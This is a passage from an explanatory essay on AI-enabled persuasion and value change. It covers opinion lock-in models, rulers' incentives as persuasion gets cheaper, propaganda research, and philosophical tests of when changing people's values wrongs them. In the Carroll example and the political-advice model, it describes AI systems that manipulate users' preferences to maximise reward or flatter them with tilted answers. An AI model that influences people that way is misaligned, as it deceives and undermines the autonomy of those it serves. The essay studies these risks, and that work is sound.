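With 100 people, trust only has to exceed 0.1 in each direction to cross the threshold. But real companies have millions of users, and an AI can't learn much from each one. If the AI gave each person a weight of 1/*n*, the multiplier would equal *λ*₂, and lock-in would happen only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also note that people check facts and that AI systems have sources of ability besides human opinion, both of which the mathematical model leaves out.

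The proof doesn't show how wrong the final estimate will be. If people's early errors are independent, they mostly cancel out in a large population, and the locked-in estimate may be close to the truth. The error would be larger if everyone's early evidence was biased in the same direction, as it might be if they had all read the same state newspapers. The loop could then preserve a government's slant long after the government had stopped promoting it.

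### A simulation and a year of conversations

The mathematical model concerns a question with a right answer. To study opinions that mix facts with values, Qiu and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play both 100 people and the authority they consulted. Each simulated person started with a view taken from the debating forum r/ChangeMyView, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, the authority read all 100 statements and issued a combined one, and the simulated people revised their own. After 200 rounds, they had converged near one extreme on each of the four topics.

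All 100 simulated people were the same model, with instructions about how much to trust the authority. Real people differ more, and they encounter evidence and have friends who disagree. The simulation shows that an authority with no knowledge of its own can unite a divided group, but not how often this happens among real people.

To get evidence about real users, the researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a free website over about a year. They extracted millions of concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related ideas on neighbouring branches. Then they measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages tended to be on the tree, focusing on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

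If the hypothesis is right, diversity should fall over time, and fall faster each time a new version trained on more recent human data replaces the old one. Evidence for the first prediction was mixed, since diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The second prediction had more support, because the trend turned downward at all three version changes with usable data. Among the most active 1% of users, tracked individually, all six diversity measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were clearly more than chance.

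Several other things could have caused the drop. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so people use it more for those and less for everything else. Users may have moved between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, or to other companies' chatbots. GPT-4 was missing from the data for four months, and different people may have been using the site when it came back. Qiu and colleagues adjusted for some of these possibilities and argue that gradual changes wouldn't produce sudden turns on particular dates, but say they aren't certain what caused the drops.

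The measure also captures what people talk about more than what they believe. Two users who both ask about abortion add little to the measured diversity even if they disagree, and a user who stops asking about religion may be just as devout as before. The researchers did not observe whether the new versions had learned their views from users, which is half of the proposed loop. They suggest that AI companies could test the hypothesis properly by randomly varying what their chatbots tell different users and following those users for longer.

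## What cheaper persuasion leads rulers to do

In the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues describe, a population can settle on a belief that nobody chose for it. A ruler who could pay to change public opinion, by contrast, would have to decide what she wanted it to be. A model that the economist Nadav Kunievsky published in 2025 implies that a ruler who needs majorities may prefer an evenly divided public to one that fully agrees with her.

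The model concerns a ruling group and a single policy, such as the detention law. A share *p* of the public supports the law. The rulers can have the law only if *p* is at least one half, and can go without it only if *p* is at most one half. Getting the policy they want is worth *H* to them. They can also pay to change *p*, and the cost rises steeply with the size of the shift. One cost with this property is

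cost = *k* × (shift in *p*)²

so a shift twice as large costs four times as much. The number *k* measures how expensive persuasion is, and better AI would lower it.

### Buying a majority

Suppose *H* = 1 and *k* = 25, and a ruler in her last year of office wants the detention law. If 35% of the public support it, she needs another 15 points to reach 50%, which cost 25 × 0.15² = 0.56. The law is worth 1 to her, so she persuades them. If only 20% support it, she needs 30 points, which cost 25 × 0.3² = 2.25. That is more than the law is worth to her, so she doesn't try to change opinion and goes without the law.

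If *k* falls to 4, those 30 points cost 0.36 and she buys them. She will pay for a shift as long as *k* × shift² is no more than *H*, so

largest worthwhile shift = √(*H*/*k*)

This is 20 points when *k* = 25 and 50 points when *k* = 4, which is enough to win a majority for a law that nobody supported at first. In either case she stops at exactly half support, because extra supporters cost money and don't benefit her.

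### Why a ruler might want an even split

Most rulers expect to govern for more than a year, and what they want can change. Suppose a ruler doesn't want the detention law this year because foreign lenders object to it, but there is an even chance that bombings will make her want it next year. Support for the law is 35%, so she already has the majority she needs against it. If she does nothing now, she has an even chance of having to pay 0.56 next year, an expected cost of 0.28.

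She can do better by starting early. Raising support to 40% now costs 0.06 and leaves only 10 points to gain next year. Gaining those would cost 0.25, or 0.13 on average, so her expected total is 0.19. She still gets what she wants this year, because 60% of the public oppose the law. The table gives her best choice for two levels of support and two levels of cost. Losses include what she spends and the value of the law if she has to go without it.

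| Support now | *k* | Expected loss if she does nothing now | Best level of support to aim for now | Expected loss if she aims for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 25 | 0.28 | 40% | 0.19 |
| 20% | 25 | 0.50 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 35% | 4 | 0.045 | 40% | 0.03 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.18 | 30% | 0.12 |

If opinion were split exactly 50-50, the ruler could pass or drop the law without persuading anyone. Kunievsky proves that this is the best position for a single ruler with an unlimited future. Such a ruler never pushes opinion further from an even split, and leaves it alone once it is even.

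In the table, cheaper persuasion changes the ruler's target only when support starts at 20%. When it starts at 35%, she aims for 40% at either cost, because persuasion will also be cheaper next year and she has less need to prepare now. Kunievsky's proof that lower costs lead to larger moves doesn't cover this case, because it changes only today's cost of persuasion and holds the value of each future position fixed. When he solved the model numerically with low costs in every period, rulers stepped in from a much wider range of starting points, and opinion reached an even split sooner.

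The ruler has this motive because she doesn't know what she will want later. If the chance that she will want the law next year is 10% instead of 50%, she aims for about 36% support. If the chance is zero, she spends nothing on persuasion. Kunievsky notes that AI may also improve forecasting. That would weaken rulers' incentive to divide the public in normal times, but strengthen it during unusual periods that they expect to end soon.

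### Rivals who take turns

Kunievsky then adds a rival who always wants the opposite policy and takes over at the next term. Suppose *k* is 25 for both sides, the government wants the detention law, and 60% of the public support it. The rival is willing to shift opinion by up to 20 points. It needs a shift of only 10 points to bring support down to 50%, so it will make that shift and repeal the law.

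The government can prevent repeal by raising support for the law to 70% before it leaves office. Repeal would then cost the rival 25 × 0.2² = 1, exactly what repeal is worth to it, and the model assumes that in this case the rival leaves the law in place. This costs the government 0.25 and preserves the law for another term. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock". A semi-lock protects only one of the two policies, so if the government comes to oppose the law while out of office, it will have entrenched a law it no longer wants.

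Rivalry can therefore give a government a reason to build consensus, but how much consensus it needs depends on the cost of persuasion.

| *k* for both sides | Largest shift the rival would pay for | Support needed to keep the law safe | Cost of getting there from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 60% | 0 |
| 25 | 20 points | 70% | 0.25 |
| 16 | 25 points | 75% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 50 points | 100% | 0.64 |
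| 2 | 71 points | No level is safe | – |

As persuasion gets cheaper, the government at first has to build a larger majority. Once *k* falls below 4, the rival can afford to overturn even unanimous support, so the government has no reason to build a consensus. In Kunievsky's long-run calculations, opinion converges on an even split when costs are low for both sides. Each side can then get its way cheaply whenever it takes office, and the detention law might be repealed or reinstated with every change of government.

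### How far the assumptions hold

Kunievsky calls an even split "maximal polarization", but most people call a country polarised when its people hold strong views and dislike the other side. The model measures neither, so a public split evenly over the detention law could hold mild views and get on well. The model also has only one issue. A ruler who wanted a free hand on ten laws would want an even split on each, and neighbours who disagreed about detention might agree about taxes. She would probably not want two hostile camps, because people with fierce views are harder to persuade.

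A ruler might want hostile camps for a different reason. Svolik (2020), in *When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue*, argues that voters in polarised societies fail to punish leaders who subvert democracy, because doing so means voting for a candidate they strongly oppose. For example, a voter who rates the harm of her president dismissing judges at 3 and the harm of the other party winning at 2 will vote against him. If she comes to fear the other party more and rates the harm of its victory at 6, she will vote for him. So a president who plans to dismiss judges gains from making each side fear the other, even if that makes opinion on particular laws harder to change.

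The sharp threshold at one half is also questionable. It fits a referendum, but many rulers work hard to win by more than they need. The Monkey Cage's *Electoral Fraud* (2009) quotes the political scientist Alberto Simpser, who notes that many manipulated elections end in overwhelming victories, although people usually associate cheating with close elections. In *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections*, Simpser argues that a huge margin makes a government look strong, which discourages challenges from officials, unions and businesses as well as voters. East Germany's rulers, for example, reported winning almost 99% of the vote in May 1989. Simpser studied the manipulation of elections, which need not involve changing anyone's opinion. But if a landslide is valuable in itself, a ruler who can persuade cheaply has a reason to keep persuading people after winning over half of them.

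In the model, the public never resists persuasion, and opinion stays where a ruler puts it until someone pays to move it again. But Huang's Chinese readers thought less of their country after reading crude propaganda, so a ruler may pay for a message and lose support. Shifts in opinion also fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, only about 15% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If the ruler who raised support from 35% to 40% kept only 15% of that gain, her expected loss would be 0.32, compared with 0.28 if she had done nothing. Fading would weaken a semi-lock too, because support could fall below the safe level before the rival took office.

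The formula also assigns the same cost to raising support from 90% to 100% as to raising it from 50% to 60%, although the last 10% of people would probably include the law's most determined opponents. This makes the 100% row in the rivalry table unrealistic. Real governments would probably lose the ability to protect a policy well before *k* fell to 4.

The model assumes that persuasion costs both sides the same, which leaves out one of the more worrying possibilities. Suppose a government controls the main AI systems, so that its own *k* falls to 4 while its rival's stays at 25. The government can then raise support from 60% to 70% at a cost of 0.04, but undoing this would still cost the rival 1. Unequal access therefore makes a policy much easier to lock in than equal access does.

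In the model, the two sides also take turns in power regardless of public opinion. A real government might instead use cheap persuasion to win the next election and keep its rival out of power.

### Rulers who need no majority

If a ruler can impose the detention law without majority support, then in the model he has no reason to spend anything on persuasion, whatever it costs. Yet such rulers produce a great deal of propaganda. They still have to prevent revolt, which depends more on keeping people from acting together than on winning them over.

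*Persuasion and Domination* (Carter and Carter, 2023) compares propaganda across autocracies using more than 8 million articles from state-run newspapers in 59 countries. It uses lists of positive and negative words to measure how favourably the newspapers wrote about the government. Where elections put real pressure on the ruler, the newspapers tried to persuade readers. They admitted some bad news and policy failures so that readers would believe the rest. Carter and Carter compare these newspapers' treatment of the government to Fox News's coverage of Republicans.

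Where the ruler could rely on repression, newspapers praised him absurdly, left out the opposition and openly threatened readers with violence. According to CDDRL's account of the research, this was meant to show that the regime could survive without citizens' support, so that it would not have to punish them. Wedeen explained the cult of Hafiz al-Asad similarly. A persuasive chatbot would add little to propaganda meant to intimidate.

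Countries with competitive elections differ from those without them in many other ways, so elections may not explain the whole difference in tone.

China's government has also had people write social media posts while posing as ordinary citizens. In 2014 a blogger released emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) found 43,757 such posts in these emails and estimated that the government produced about 448 million a year nationwide.

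About 80% of the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary heroes, and hardly any contained an argument. In wider samples, including one drawn from 100 counties, cheerleading made up 51 to 64% of posts and argument at most 6%. Journalists and most scholars had assumed that the writers argued with the government's critics.

King and colleagues infer that the government wanted to distract people from subjects that might bring them onto the streets. This fits their earlier finding that Chinese censors allow a lot of criticism but remove posts that could lead to collective action. It is still an inference from the content and timing of posts from 2013 and 2014. A government with this aim might use AI to produce more distraction at a lower cost and never use it to argue, because an argument about the detention law would remind people of the law.

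Rulers can also keep their opponents apart without changing anyone's opinion. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2003) models a ruler who plunders the whole country and stays in power because people have to cooperate to remove him.

Suppose farmers and miners each produce 100 and the ruler takes 40 from each group. Both would gain 40 by deposing him together. But if the farmers propose it, he can seize everything they have, cancel the miners' tax and pay the miners 10 as well. The miners would have 110 if they stayed loyal and 100 if he fell, so they would refuse. The farmers foresee this and never make the proposal. The ruler stays in power even though everyone hates him, and he never has to carry out the threat. Acemoglu and colleagues expect this kind of rule to be more common where oil, minerals or foreign aid give the ruler money to buy off opponents.

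### Rulers who wanted unity

Many governments have spent heavily on making their people more alike. In 1860, French was a foreign language to half the children in France. Over the following decades, schools taught children their rulers' language and culture. Giuliano, Reich and Riboni (2022) argue in *What Motivates Leaders to Invest in Nation-Building?* that rulers make this effort when they feel threatened.

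Democracy is one such threat, and rulers who expect ordinary people to gain power have a reason to start shaping what those people want before they gain it. Michele Coppino, who wrote Italy's compulsory schooling law of 1877, wanted the masses to be "content to remain in the condition that nature had assigned to them". Giuliano and colleagues report that, among 172 countries between 1925 and 2014, unstable autocracies were more likely than stable ones to expand education.

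Paglayan found that countries in Europe and Latin America made primary school compulsory an average of 52 years before they became democracies, so many of these laws can't have been responses to an imminent loss of power. Governments also had other reasons to build schools, such as the need for skilled workers. But Coppino's aim closely resembles a semi-lock, because a ruling class that expected to lose power tried to leave behind a public that would keep its policies.

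The other threat is war. When states fought with small paid armies, rulers could reward soldiers directly. Armies of millions needed conscripts who thought the country was worth defending, so governments provided schools and health care and taught people to value the nation. Giuliano and colleagues argue that governments too poor to provide much relied more on hatred of foreigners. A ruler who needs soldiers benefits from uniting well over half the population. Kunievsky's model does not include this benefit.

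Rulers did not always want unity, though. Britain made schooling compulsory at home in 1870, but not in its colony of Trinidad until 1921. Colonial rulers could leave if they lost power, and a strong national identity might have helped independence movements. The sociologist Charles Tilly similarly argued that a population with one language and religion might unite against a king's demands.

These cases are compatible with Kunievsky's result because they mostly concern identity and loyalty, while his model concerns one policy. A government could want citizens who all love their country but are evenly split on the detention law. However, governments paid for mass schooling because they were afraid, even though it was expensive and unpopular, which is evidence against the idea that rulers shape opinion mainly when it is cheap.

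AI could help a ruler pursue either aim. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two randomised trials with representative samples of Americans, in which chatbots significantly reduced polarisation. A divided public wouldn't prove that a ruler had wanted division, since flattering AI advice could also cause it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI adviser that balances accuracy against pleasing the person it advises, so it tilts its answers towards what that person would like to believe. People who recognise the flattery can discount it, though they still learn less than from a frank adviser. People who don't recognise it mistake it for information, and those who began with opposite politics end up disagreeing about the facts as well.

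## When a change of values wrongs the people changed

A ruler who can easily persuade people may end up with citizens who want exactly what she wants. She can then tell critics that she is only giving the public what it asks for. Utilitarians often judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, and by that measure it is hard to say what harm she has done.

Suppose 80% of a country's citizens value a free press. The government spends a year vilifying journalists, and by the end only 30% still value it. Suppose too that people's values have changed and not just their beliefs, so that refuting the stories about journalists wouldn't restore the old values. The government then proposes to close the independent newspapers.

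| Values that count | Support for keeping the press open | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Old values only | 80% | Keep it open |
| New values only | 30% | Close it |
| Old and new equally | 55% | Keep it open |
| Both, with new values weighted three times as heavily | 42.5% | Close it |

Someone might give the new values more weight because people will live with them for longer. But the polls don't show how much more weight to give them, and whether the change wronged people depends on that amount.

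Counting only current values has the strange consequence that a government treats its people better the more thoroughly it changes their values. Before the campaign, 80% of people had the press policy they wanted. If the government closes the newspapers afterwards, 70% will, so the campaign has left fewer people satisfied. But if the campaign had cut support for a free press to 10%, closing the newspapers would satisfy 90%, and the campaign would count as an improvement.

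Counting only people's old values isn't safe either. Under that rule, a public that grew up with censorship and later came to value a free press would have to go back to censorship.

Individuals face a similar puzzle. Someone deciding whether to have a child may expect parenthood to change what she values. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* addresses whether she should decide by the values she has now or the ones she will have later. But she at least makes the decision herself, whereas in the press example the government decides for everyone.

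### The same numbers with opposite verdicts

Developers of AI systems face this choice too, because a system that learns to please its users can do so by changing what pleases them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents each state of mind a person could be in with a reward function, a rule that scores everything the AI might do from the point of view of someone in that state.

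In one of their examples, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob starts as a sceptic, who scores each day of being left alone at 10 and each day of conspiracy theories at −100. One day's exposure turns him into a believer, who scores further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the exposure stops, he becomes a sceptic again. Over ten days, the totals are:

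| Values used to judge | Left alone every day | Shown conspiracy theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| The sceptic's | 100 | −1,000 |
| The believer's | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Whichever Bob holds each day | 100 | 800 |
| Whichever Bob holds at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

An AI that adds up Bob's daily reactions will convert him, because it loses 100 on the first day and gains 100 on each of the next nine. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to following this rule. Chatbots are usually trained on ratings that people give after reading the answers, which is more like judging by the values Bob holds at the end.

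Judging by Bob's first values protects him only because he started as a sceptic. If he had started as a believer, the AI would keep him one and pull him back if he drifted away. Following someone's first values can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

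A more promising rule judges the result by the values a person would have had if the AI had done nothing. This protects Bob, but it also stops an AI from helping anyone develop better values than they would have reached without it. A stricter rule lets the AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to hold. In Bob's case, that means leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either allows influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical.

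In a second case, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad the AI nudged her and wants it to do so even when she is tired. Many people would say that the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, even though every score is the same in both cases.

The comparison between Bob and Diana shows that counting satisfied preferences isn't enough to distinguish a good change from a bad one. The difference depends on something the count leaves out, such as how the change came about or what it did to the person's life. This holds even if, as one could object, Bob has only picked up false beliefs and Diana has only shaken off her tiredness, so neither has changed values. Carroll and colleagues accept that their scores mix values with beliefs and moods, and think separating them would be very hard.

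### Power that prevents complaints

The social theorist Steven Lukes thinks a government can have power over people who never object to what it does. It can close a newspaper while readers protest, or keep parliament from debating the closure. It can also shape what readers believe and want, so that they have no complaint. Lukes suggested that this might be "the supreme exercise of power", in a passage quoted by Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4* (2013).

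On this account, power over the citizens harms them by leading them to act against their own interests. If the detention law is filling prisons with innocent people, citizens who have stopped caring about newspapers have given up a way to learn of it before they are arrested themselves. In *How Are Ideologies False?*, Leiter similarly reads Karl Marx as holding that ideological beliefs are mistaken in that they are not in the interests of the people who accept them.

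Lukes has to define people's interests without relying on what they say they want. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (2013) reports that critics object to his defining interests by hypothetical desires. An observer must work out what citizens would want if nobody had this power over them, and two observers who disagree can't settle it by polling the citizens. The political scientist James Scott raised a different doubt, arguing that oppressed people usually see through their rulers and only pretend to consent, in which case their values haven't changed.

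*The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness* (Kogelmann, 2025) discusses another objection, that nobody has explained how a ruling class's ideas come to dominate. This objection is weaker when a government writes the textbooks and censors the news, since both have measurable effects. It is stronger against claims that a whole society has absorbed its rulers' outlook without anyone in particular teaching it.

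The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a state's coercive power doesn't justify that power if the power itself produced the acceptance. For example, a government that used its control of television to turn the public against journalists couldn't then cite public approval to justify closing newspapers. Applying this test doesn't require identifying people's real interests.

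Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, describes a state that indoctrinates children through compulsory schooling. The indoctrination works only because the state can force parents to send their children to school. But Aytac thinks Williams's test is too broad. A citizen may accept her state because its power over other people, such as a foreign enemy, has become part of her identity. That power has produced her acceptance, but the state has never used it on her, so Aytac doubts that the state dominates her.

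### Wanting less because less is available

In a fable by La Fontaine, a starving fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are unripe. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to question whether satisfying people's wants is a good standard of justice. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he was sure he couldn't have them, yet a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping them from him. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person forms it by adjusting to restricted options.

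In the press example, if the government closes the newspapers first and readers gradually stop missing them, their indifference is an adaptive preference. If a campaign instead turns readers against newspapers they can still buy, their dislike isn't an adaptive preference, though the change may be objectionable for other reasons. The Beijing students who showed little interest in foreign news until researchers rewarded them for reading it may have adapted to not having it.

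According to Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Elster objects to adaptive preferences because they aren't autonomous. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum object more to what people go without. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* describes their main concern as self-abnegation, in which deprived people come to ask for little.

Nussbaum met women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or buses and didn't think this was bad, because they had never known anything else. But she doesn't object every time people adjust their desires to their circumstances. A child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird spares himself a lifetime of frustration. According to *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014), Nussbaum thinks we can tell these cases apart only if we know which goods people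 have a right to expect. She therefore drew up a list of central human capabilities, opportunities that a government must provide and citizens may use or ignore.

An objective account of well-being holds that some things are good for people whatever they think of them. This is the firmest answer to the ruler who says that everyone is content. If being able to learn what the government is doing is one of those things, closing the newspapers harms the 70% who no longer care as well as the 30% who do. But someone has to choose what goes on the list of goods, and people who reject an item will ask what entitles anyone to overrule them. Nussbaum later moved away from grounding her list in an objective account of the good life, and towards a basis that people with different ideas of a good life could share.

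### Getting around a person's judgement

A government can wrong people by the way it changes their minds even if they end up no worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only because it does harm, since tricking someone for her own good can also be wrong. The more common explanation is that manipulation damages autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own judgement. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who treats reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it works.

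The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. A manipulated person still makes her own choice, and Buss argues that a sensible person wouldn't want a life free of manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. Defenders of the autonomy view can reply that someone acting on false information still chooses but is less able to achieve her own aims. They can also say that the tricks people welcome in courtship aren't wrongful. That reply seems to fit governments better than lovers, because citizens can't easily leave a government whose tricks they dislike.

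Many philosophers think the wrong of manipulating someone can be outweighed. If a woman is about to text an abusive former partner, a friend who manipulates her out of it may be doing the right thing, though persuading her with reasons would have been better. On this view, a government with a good cause can sometimes justify manipulation, but it has a duty to look for an honest method first.

### Whether people can steer the change

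*Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, by the researcher Nora Ammann, calls a change of values illegitimate if people can't determine its course for themselves or correct it, or if something seriously impedes them from doing so. This test applies to the process of change, regardless of whether the new values are better.

Her examples concern jazz. One man finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he keeps going to concerts until he loves it. He could have stopped at any time. A woman comes to love jazz after joining a cult that worships it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Both end up with the same taste, but only the man steered his own change. A third case falls in between, where someone becomes obsessed with jazz after a website keeps recommending videos of it. Nobody forced him to watch, but he never set out to like jazz, and the site may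 have exploited habits he found hard to control.

Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, similarly distinguishes a change of values that someone else brings about in a person from one that is the person's own work. She argues that people can work their way towards values they don't yet have, which she calls aspiration. This matters for Ammann's test, because if people could only serve the values they already had, nobody could steer towards new ones.

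Ammann applies the test to whole populations. A company whose recommendations shape what millions of people watch can profit by making their tastes simpler and easier to predict. She considers this illegitimate, because users play no meaningful part in the change and the system's design makes it harder for them to change course. A commenter on her essay replied that such systems don't always make people more predictable, and that even a well-meaning company wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to specify which changes are legitimate.

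By this test, a campaign against a free press is more troubling than an equally successful campaign against, say, opera, because it can end up removing one of the means people would use to reconsider. While independent newspapers are still open, a reader who has turned against journalists may come across a story that changes her mind again, and closing the newspapers takes that chance away.

### Everyone's values come from somewhere

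No one chooses their first values. Parents teach children to share and tell the truth long before the children can judge those values. The 80% who valued a free press before the campaign may have learned to do so at school, or from newspapers that had an interest in promoting it. If the government's campaign was wrong because it shaped people's values, then the earlier influences that shaped their values were wrong too.

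There is also no way to find out what the public would have valued if left alone. Carroll and colleagues assume that an AI can do nothing, but admit that it is hard to say what this would mean in practice. Doing nothing is even harder to define for a government that runs schools, because leaving a subject out of the timetable also shapes values. When German states stopped requiring religious lessons, pupils grew up less religious.

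These facts rule out any test that requires values to be free of influence, but they don't show that every influence is equally acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps his rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, a state can't avoid teaching some values, but it can avoid lying to pupils, punishing their questions or banning books that contradict it.

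Ammann's test is harder to apply to children, since a six-year-old can't steer her own education. Ammann leaves parenting and schooling for later work. A natural extension would be to consider whether the child will be able to reconsider her values when she is older, which depends on whether she learns to weigh evidence and meets people who think differently.

Moral progress is a more serious difficulty. Campaigners against slavery changed what people cared about, many of them by arousing pity and shame. A rule that always favored people's earlier values would have favored those of slaveholders. Tests based on how values change handle this case better, because the campaigners' opponents could publish replies and their audiences could make up their own minds. But some progress has come through law and compulsory schooling, which gave people less say. Ammann accepts that her test would rule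 out some improvements. It would forbid pressing a button that instantly turned everyone in the world against war, unless the change somehow came about legitimately for each person. Someone with an objective account of well-being would find it hard to see what is wrong with pressing it.

The remaining objection is that telling contented people they have been manipulated insults them. Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state owes its citizens: letting them live by their own convictions, and recognising those convictions as worth taking seriously. Nussbaum's list can show the first kind because it offers opportunities without forcing anyone to take them. A state fails to show the second if it officially treats a woman's contentment with her life as a symptom of deprivation, even if it never interferes with her. Terlazzo thinks an acceptable account of adaptive preferences has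 to show both kinds of respect, and that Nussbaum's shows only the first.

A partial reply is that a charge of manipulation is a complaint about the government. It doesn't imply that the citizens are stupid or that their opinions are wrong, since deception can lead a person to a sensible opinion. The charge also needs evidence, such as the difference in outlook between Chinese students who used the new textbooks and those who used the old ones. Without evidence, anyone could dismiss an opponent's values as the product of propaganda. The remedy needn't be insulting either, since reopening the newspapers leaves the 70% free to read them, argue with them or ignore them.

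Even so, the reply doesn't fully answer Terlazzo. Lukes, Elster and Nussbaum all, to some degree, give people's current values less weight because of where those values came from, and that means taking those people less seriously.

### Hatred, re-education and reconciliation

Whether a change of values wrongs people can depend heavily on the test used, as three historical cases show. Nazi schools and youth groups taught racial hatred, which some pupils still held half a century later. After the war, the Allies tried to re-educate the Germans. After the genocide in Rwanda, a new government used broadcasts to encourage people to think of themselves as Rwandans instead of Hutus or Tutsis.

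| Test | Nazi indoctrination | Allied re-education | Rwandan national identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people accept the new values? | Many did | Slowly, and more in later generations | Many seem to have |
| Did the state's coercive power produce that acceptance? | Largely | Partly | Partly |
| Did the method exploit or bypass judgement? | Yes | Less, where it relied on evidence | Unclear |
| Did the new values make people's lives objectively better? | No | Yes | Probably |
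| Could people question and correct the change? | Hardly at all | Little at first, much more later in the West | Only to a limited extent |

In the Nazi case, the gravest wrong was to the people the pupils learned to hate. But by most of the tests, the regime wronged the pupils too. It lied to them about biology, forced them into its youth movement and kept opposing views from them. It also taught them to admire a war in which many of them died. The exception is the adaptive preference account, which hardly applies because the pupils weren't adjusting to something they couldn't have. If we judge only by how many preferences are satisfied, we can't condemn what happened to a man who grew up to hate Jews and never regretted it.

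The tests give conflicting results for Allied re-education. The occupiers didn't ask the Germans' permission, and the policy was an imposition by the values many Germans still held. Williams's test also counts against it to the extent that the occupation produced the Germans' acceptance, and so does Ammann's, at least for the first years. An objective account supports the policy because it helped people live peacefully with neighbours they had learned to despise.

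The disagreement narrows when each method is considered separately. Making citizens walk through a concentration camp was coercive, but it showed them something true and left them to draw their own conclusions. Conditions afterwards also matter. West Germans soon had rival parties and newspapers and could have argued that the occupiers had been wrong, while East Germans had a new ruling party that also controlled the schools and the press. So Ammann's test can give different results for re-education in the two halves of the country, although in both it began under an occupying army that rejected Nazism.

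Rwanda is the hardest of the three cases. The broadcasts seem to have eased ethnic distrust, and after a genocide that could save lives. Even someone who thinks that state propaganda always wrongs its audience might accept that the wrong was justified here. But it is hard to know how far Rwandans could safely contest the new identity. A young woman who thinks that officials favour one group has to mention the groups to complain. If she can do so safely, she can keep the shared identity and use it to demand equal treatment. If she can't, the policy that reconciled her with her neighbours also protects the government from her complaint. If she then comes to believe she has nothing to complain about, the government is exercising the kind of power that Lukes described.

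## The case for treating it as a safety problem

Most AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what their owners or users want. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that this might not be enough, because the people giving the instructions may not be safe either. He used the term "human safety problems" for the ways human values and judgement can fail under new conditions or deliberate attack. If Dai is right, engineers whose AI helped a ruler talk her citizens out of valuing a free press should count that as a failure, even if the AI worked exactly as its owner intended.

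### Values outside familiar conditions

Dai started from two known weaknesses of machine learning. A system can fail under distributional shift, when conditions differ from those it was trained in. For example, a self-driving car trained in sunshine may misread a snowy road. A system can also fail on an adversarial example, an input that exploits its flaws, such as a photograph of a cat that an image classifier labels as a lorry because a few pixels were altered. Dai saw no reason to think human values were free of either weakness.

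People form their values in a narrow range of situations. Dai asked what someone should do if conscious creatures had evolved by accident inside her computer game. May she switch it off? Does it matter whether she saves the game first, if she never plans to resume it? What if identical creatures live in other copies of the game? Her instincts didn't develop to answer such questions. Leaving the game on isn't clearly safe either, because it might use up resources that could do more good elsewhere.

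AI could put people in unfamiliar situations without anyone meaning any harm. It could give them new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or pastimes far more addictive than today's social media. An AI that searches through millions of possibilities for whatever a user likes most may find something that exploits a quirk in her judgement. If she asks it for moral arguments, it may give her one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai accepted that some of this would happen without AI, but he expected AI to speed up new technology more than our understanding of how to handle it.

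### Why attack may be easier than defence

Dai's other concern was deliberate attacks on people's values. If many people own powerful AI systems that obey them, each owner can gain by using those systems to change other people's values, even if the victims lose more than the attacker gains.

He thought attackers would have the advantage because they can easily measure success. A government that wants support for the detention law can have an AI write 20 messages, test each on a sample of citizens and keep the one that wins the most approval. To train an AI to protect citizens, someone has to tell it which messages are manipulation and which are useful information. This is harder to judge, because a report about bombings may lead a citizen to support the law whether it misleads her or teaches her something true.

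Suppose a protective AI judges 90% of messages correctly, and 50 of the 1,000 messages a citizen receives each month are manipulative. The AI blocks 45 of those, but it also blocks 95 of the 950 honest ones, so about two-thirds of what it blocks is honest. An attacker who sends 20 versions of a message, each with an independent 10% chance of getting through, does well:

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

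The citizen could block all outside messages, but Dai noted that she would then lose the conversations that might improve her values. This puts open-minded people at a further disadvantage. A man who is certain that only the glory of his god matters can tell his AI to block anything that might change his mind, but someone who thinks she may be wrong about what matters can't do that.

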